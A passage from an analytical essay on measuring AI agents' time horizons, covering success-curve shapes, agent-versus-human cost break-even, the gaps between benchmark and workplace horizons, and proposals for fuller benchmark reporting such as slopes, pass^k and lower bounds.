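If an attempt takes few resources and a reliable check takes almost none, failures do little harm and even a low success rate is useful. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can discard a hundred bad ones and keep the one that passes. The decision then depends on the average number of attempts per success, which is 1/p for a success rate of p.

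| Length of task | Exponential | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50% horizon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times the horizon | 16 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 16 times the horizon | 65,536 | 39 | 6.3 |

These averages are for a user who tries each task only once. Retrying the same task can take far more attempts, because agents fail some tasks every time.

The 50% time horizon can understate danger for the same reason. Someone looking for a security flaw in any of 100 programs needs only one success. If an agent has an independent 5% chance with each program, the chance of finding at least one flaw is 99.4%. For an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon, the 5% horizon is 17 hours on the exponential curve, 46 hours on the Weibull and about 540 hours on the logistic. The attacker can test private copies of the programs without anyone noticing. On a live system, a failed attempt might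 alert the defenders, so failures matter again.

### The cost of an agent with a half-life

One argument about the economics of AI agents assumes that their success rate has a half-life, falling exponentially as tasks get longer. The number of attempts per success then rises exponentially, while a person's wages rise only in proportion to the length of the task. Beyond some length, people are therefore always cheaper, and lower computing prices hardly change that length.

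To test this, suppose that a person always succeeds and that one attempt by the agent costs a share r of the person's wages for the task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, each success costs r/p of those wages on average, so the agent is cheaper than the person whenever p is greater than r. The table gives the longest task on which the agent is cheaper, as a multiple of its 50% time horizon.

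| Cost of one attempt (r) | Exponential | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the wages | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.4 | 39 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 23 | 2,100 |

Cutting the cost of an attempt from 10% of the wages to 1% only doubles the break-even length on the exponential curve, but triples it on the Weibull and multiplies it by more than 50 on the logistic. The claim that cheaper computing hardly helps therefore depends on the exponential, or half-life, model, which Ord has abandoned. The logistic figure isn't a forecast, because the break-even length at 1% is 2,100 horizons, or about four years of full-time work for an agent with a four-hour horizon, and nobody has measured success rates on tasks that long.

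Doubling the 50% time horizon doubles the break-even length on all three curves, provided their shape stays the same. On the exponential curve, one doubling raises the break-even length as much as that tenfold cut in cost does. On the logistic curve, it takes nearly six doublings to match the effect of the cut.

The argument is stronger when people have to check the results. If checking each attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the task, r can't fall below 20%, even if computing is free. The agent then stops being cheaper somewhere between 2.3 and 10 times its horizon, depending on the curve. This favours work that a program can check, such as code with good tests. Computing can be expensive too. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's top researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents.

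### What a pass or a fail leaves out

The threshold c/(1 + c) depends on the average cost of a failure, which a record of passes and failures does not contain. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are obvious crashes that cost 0.1 each. Another succeeds 98% of the time, but its failures silently corrupt a database and cost 99 each. The average value of a task is 0.89 with the first agent and −1.00 with the second. Yet if the second agent succeeds more often at every task length, it has the longer time horizon at every success rate.

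Rare disasters can account for most of the average damage per failure. If 999 failures in 1,000 each do 1 unit of damage and the other does 10,000, the average is about 11, and the break-even success rate rises from 50% to 92%. An evaluation with 700 failed runs would have about an even chance of including no such disaster, in which case its results would not reveal the problem even if staff recorded the damage from every failure.

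Benchmarks also count some unacceptable work as successful. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. If the same share of passing work were unacceptable at every task length, an 80% horizon would really be a 40% horizon, and the success rate would not exceed 50% even on the shortest tasks.

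A maintainer who reads every change would catch this kind of failure and lose only the time spent reading, while a company that accepts whatever passes the tests would later find its code harder to maintain.

### Benchmark horizons and workplace horizons

Naam's comparison in November 2026 started a dispute over whether benchmark horizons apply to real work. Naam found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google at 80% success. Naam also found 111-fold and 114-fold gaps between the companies' internal figures and *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that used METR's trend.

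OpenAI's figures come from research tasks that its agents did at work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, then estimated how many the agents completed without human intervention. The table gives the results for two groups. Its horizons come from a logistic curve through two points, one for each group, placed at the group's geometric midpoint (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

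| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Completed, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison. Over seven months, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. Naam's finding of slow growth at OpenAI is about the 80% horizon, and someone who needed only a 50% success rate would see much faster progress.

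The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they lie far outside the range of task lengths in the two groups. If the agents had completed 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for that month would be 9 minutes, and the horizon's growth would be nearly twofold.

Naam takes Google's figure from the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

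Part of the gap may exist because METR and OpenAI base their estimates on different people. METR uses the times of newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers in METR's own comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

OpenAI also counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without human intervention. If a researcher stepped in to save time, the task counted as a failure, even though the agent might have finished it alone. Nobody steps in during METR's tests. Both differences would make OpenAI's horizon look shorter than METR's even if the agents were equally capable in both settings.

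Naam's addendum lists three objections from critics:

- **The Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure.** An error in converting index scores into METR horizons would affect every gap with the extrapolated horizons. At 50% success, a comparison with METR's own results gives a smaller gap. METR's November update reportedly put the best AI models at about a working week, or 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures.
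- **Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.** This could help explain why the best extrapolated horizon in September was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. It can't explain the gaps of 33 and 41 times, which compare the same AI models. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable figures.
- **Some workplace tasks may be impossible.** If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34. That is a large correction, but it explains only a factor of two.

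The kind of work probably explains some of the rest. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that the AI models did worse on these than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A program can check most of the tasks behind METR's earlier horizons, but much of a researcher's work can't be checked that way.

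Naam's figures are good evidence against using extrapolated METR horizons to predict the length of task an agent can complete unaided in an AI company. They are weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong, because the two sets of figures are based on different tasks, different people's times and different definitions of success.

### Where the agent's curve crosses the human curve

For many tasks, the alternative to using an agent is to pay a person, who may also fail. Suppose the person succeeds with probability q and costs w, while the agent costs a, with both costs measured as shares of the task's value. If their failures do equal harm, the agent is the better choice when

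p > q − (w − a) / (1 + c)

For example, if the person costs 0.5 and the agent 0.05, the agent can be up to 22.5 percentage points less reliable than the person and still be worth choosing when the cost of a failure, c, is 1, but less than half a point when c is 99. The more a failure costs, the more the decision depends on which of them has the higher success rate.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using that comparison to define a horizon as the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human participants. GPT-5's curve falls to 50% at 137 minutes, and the human curve does so at 98 minutes. But the human curve is shallower, so the two cross at about four and a half hours, and people do better on tasks longer than that.

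By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The formula for the crossing point helps to explain the difference. If h and β are the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and H and B are those of the human curve, then

log t = (β · log h − B · log H) / (β − B)

As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point rises sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 per doubling of human time, compared with 0.38 for people, and its curve crossed the human curve at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. At that length, both curves give a success rate of about one in 200,000.

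The post warns against taking this number literally. The number is very sensitive to the slope. If Opus 4.5's slope were 0.42 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, the crossing point would be about 8 million minutes, or 16 years. If its slope were 0.38, the curves would never cross.

The result is just as sensitive to the human data. METR has said that its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and their fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. The author recalculated the crossing points assuming a 50% human success rate at that length. Opus 4.5's crossing point fell from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model.

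The author argues that this measure is growing faster than exponentially and will reach infinity when AI models match the human slope. A statistical comparison favoured that kind of growth, but the author cautions that the result depends heavily on which AI models the analysis includes. A commenter objected that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The author replied that the slopes of OpenAI's models did show a statistically significant but noisy trend.

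A more basic problem with using the crossing point to measure progress is that an AI model could gain a longer human-relative horizon by getting worse at short tasks. Failures on easy tasks make a fitted curve shallower, as they did for Opus 4.6, and a shallower curve can cross the human one much later. The commenter suspected that this had happened with Opus 4.5, and the author agreed that the model was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models.

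Comparing success rates at a length that METR has tested avoids most of this extrapolation. At 16 hours, Opus 4.5's curve gives a success rate of 33%, which is higher than that of METR's participants but lower than that of the stronger group the author assumed. Even if the agent is more reliable than the available people, it may not be reliable enough. If an unnoticed failure did as much harm as a success did good, a 33% success rate would be well below the 50% needed to break even.

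## What should be reported beside the single number?

Evaluators can't know what decisions people will make with a 50% time horizon, so they should publish enough for each reader to find the part of the success curve that matters for their decision. Most of the options for doing this need no new runs, though some need more tasks than METR has.

### More points on the curve

METR takes its 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so better results on long tasks can shorten the 80% horizon. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the 80% horizon with the lowest total penalty under the rule Nguyen and Fithian use to compare methods, which assigns 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one.

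Suppose an agent completes 85% of 30-minute tasks and 70% of one-hour tasks. For each 30-minute run, the average penalty is 0.12 points if the horizon is above 30 minutes (15% × 0.8) and 0.17 if it is below (85% × 0.2). For each one-hour run, the average penalty is 0.24 if the horizon is above one hour and 0.14 if it is below. The best horizon is therefore between 30 minutes and an hour. It would stay there even if the agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

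The estimate is noisier, however. Nguyen and Fithian average their penalty over success levels from 75% to 85% because it varies too much at a single level. METR also tried a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. This method doesn't assume a family of curves, but the average can rise with task length and cross 80% more than once.

METR already estimates the slope and could publish it without further analysis, which would let readers calculate the horizon at any other success rate. The slope should have an interval, because much of the difference between AI models' fitted slopes is probably noise. The errors in the slope and the horizon are also related. Publishing the pair of estimates from each of METR's resamples would let readers account for this when they calculate an interval for any horizon they need.

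The slope describes the whole curve only if the curve is logistic, but observed success rates in bands of task length don't depend on that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian use bands that each cover a fourfold range of human time, centred on 1 minute, 4 minutes, 16 minutes and so on. Plotting these rates beside the fitted curves showed that METR's logistic missed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes for six AI models.

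Each band contains few tasks, and the error bars on these plots are too narrow because they treat every run as independent. With 20 tasks, six runs of each and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9 percentage points if the runs are independent, but 22 points if all six runs of a task always agree.

### Success at fixed task lengths

METR's chart shows how the length of tasks that AI models complete at a 50% success rate has grown. Nguyen and Fithian's conditional success plot instead shows how the success rate has grown at fixed task lengths. Each of its seven lines represents one task length, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, and follows the success rate across AI models in order of release. The table shows the success rates of three AI models at four task lengths, using the curves implied by METR's 50% and 80% horizons.

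| Human time of the task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 66% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 39% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 17% | 46% |

The 50% horizon grew twelvefold over that year. Someone with 15-minute tasks would have seen the failure rate fall from 20% to 9%, while someone with 16-hour tasks would have seen agents go from almost always failing to succeeding nearly half the time. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its task set during the year.

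Wide gaps between the lines on the plot mean that human time predicts success well, and uneven gaps mean that equal multiples of human time do not add equal difficulty. A logistic curve with a shared slope can't show unevenness, because it forces the gaps to be equal for equal multiples. With Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch.

Nguyen and Fithian acknowledge that exponential progress is harder to see on this plot. Its vertical axis is also unfamiliar because it uses log-odds, so a rise from 50% to 73% takes up the same height as one from 88% to 95%.

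### Consistency between runs

Two AI models with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. In the auditing benchmark *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both succeeded in 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none. Grok 4.6 succeeded in 47% of single runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%, yet both had a pass^8 of 18%.

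Evaluators can also report the share of tasks that an agent always, sometimes and never completes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Tasks completed in all 20 runs | 241 | 128 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 160 | 334 |
| Tasks never completed | 106 | 45 |

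Opus 5 would suit a company that repeats the same jobs and knows which of them the model can do, while GPT-5.4 would suit one that can check results reliably and retry.

An evaluator who already repeats each task can calculate these shares without extra runs, but the shares depend on the number of repeats. A task that an agent completes 90% of the time has about an even chance of counting as "always" after six runs, but only a 12% chance after 20. A report should therefore state how many times each task was run. Khanal and colleagues measured pass^k separately for each band of task length. This shows how consistency changes with length, but it requires enough repeated tasks in every band.

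The intended use should decide which measure comes first. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports pass^5 and omits the probability of at least one success because retries do not match the intended use.

### A bound instead of an estimate

An evaluator could report the lower end of the 95% interval, as European regulators do with the benchmark dose. The reported horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 would then be 5.3 hours instead of 12, and anyone relying on the model would be less likely to expect too much of it.

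But the lower bound also changes with the amount of testing. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, while the lower bound rose by 55%. A trend in lower bounds would reflect both better AI and more extensive evaluation.

Readers also need to know what kind of variation an interval measures. *BC-Bench* recalculates its average from random selections of its five full runs, so its interval reflects only chance variation between runs on the same tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* resamples the tasks instead, which shows how much the result depends on the tasks in the benchmark. An interval like the one in *BC-Bench* can be narrow even if a different set of tasks would give a very different result.

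### Checkpoints fixed in advance

A final pass or fail doesn't show where a run went wrong. Evaluators can find out by recording outcomes at fixed checkpoints, as Zhao did with chains of arithmetic. For a four-hour debugging task, they could write tests in advance to check whether the agent has reproduced the fault and whether its repair works on a simple case. Timing people on the same task would show how long they take to reach each checkpoint. Evaluators who chose the checkpoints after seeing the results could place them where a favoured agent did well.

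Each checkpoint needs its own test. A test for one method would fail an agent that succeeded by another, so the checkpoint should be something that every successful run must achieve. Comparing short tasks with the start of long ones also requires tasks that begin in similar ways.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, separately for each type of requirement, so that many easy checks can't hide one that never ran. This share doesn't measure how good the checks were. The same paper recommends recording the software version, budget, tools and recovery policy for every run. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a better result came from a better AI model or a larger budget.

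### Scores without a time unit

Another option is to replace the minutes with Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores. Once rescaled, these scores nearly match METR's horizons, so someone who distrusts the minutes can still accept the trend as a measure of ability on software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of human time, METR's figure should not be called a time horizon. The close match may not last, because it depends on the flat stretch covering only a small part of the range of task lengths.

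The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar method to many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

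When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. Those 3.2 doublings would give it a horizon of 21 to 33 hours, depending on which of METR's two estimates for GPT-5 is used. This is somewhat below the working week that METR's November update reportedly found. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which the same conversion turns into 64 to 99 hours. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise in step with the index, so these conversions are rough.

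A general score can also rank AI models in the wrong order for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. An ability score also leaves out the same information as a 50% horizon. If all AI models share the same slope in a logistic fit, the ability score is just the logarithm of the horizon on another scale.

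### A template filled in for GPT-5

The table is a short reporting template, filled in for GPT-5 from METR's published summaries. The last column shows what METR's public record of individual runs could add.

| Item | GPT-5 on METR's original tasks | What the run data could add |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, with 95% interval | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | Nothing further needed |
| 80% horizon | 25 min, from the same curve | A separate estimate, with an interval |
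| Slope | About 0.8 | An interval |
| Success at 15 min, 1 h, 4 h and 16 h | 86%, 66%, 39% and 17% on the fitted curve | Observed rates in bands |
| Tasks of 90 min to 3 h completed always, sometimes and never | About a third each | The same shares at other lengths |
| pass^4 on those tasks | Between about a third and a half | An exact figure |
| 99% horizon | Missing | Nothing reliable: too few tasks |
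| Outcomes at checkpoints | Missing | Nothing: only final results |
| Damage from failures | Missing | Nothing: only passes and fails |

The three shares determine the range for pass^4. The tasks that GPT-5 always completed contribute a third. A task it completed in seven of eight runs counts as one half, so the tasks with mixed results can add at most a sixth.

The template should name the task set because the result depends on it. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's 50% horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes. The 80% horizon comes from METR's original GPT-5 report, as quoted by tdo, so it should be paired with the 50% horizon from that report.

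### Will anyone read all this?

Reporting more numbers could confuse readers and give companies more chances to quote the flattering ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 had the highest chance of completing a task at least once in 20 runs, at 94%. Its developer could advertise that figure without mentioning that the model completed only 18% of tasks in all 20 runs.

A single number can still be misread. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review said that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures were complex. A company can also choose which benchmark, task set or success rate to publish. A fixed template makes selective quotation easier to spot because anyone can see which rows are missing. Public run data lets others fill in some of those rows.

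A headline can stay short if it links to the rest of the results. It could report that GPT-5 completes about half of software tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, with a plausible range of one to five hours. For the overall trend, the doubling time is enough, since it changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. A headline should not describe the highest point on METR's chart as the limit of current AI, because METR warns that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

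A company deciding whether to use an agent needs the success rate on its own tasks, at the lengths it plans to delegate, and pass^k if the jobs recur. It also needs the cost per success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates this by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, recovery and human review, by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 to run and $5 to review, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, a success costs $25. The lower end of the interval is the cautious choice for this decision.

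A safety team asking whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task should look at the upper end of the range instead, which is 66 hours for Opus 4.6. It also needs the probability of at least one success in many attempts, because an attacker may need only one. If the team relied on a 50% horizon of 12 hours when the true value was 60, it would underestimate the risk, while the company would be too optimistic if the true value was 5.
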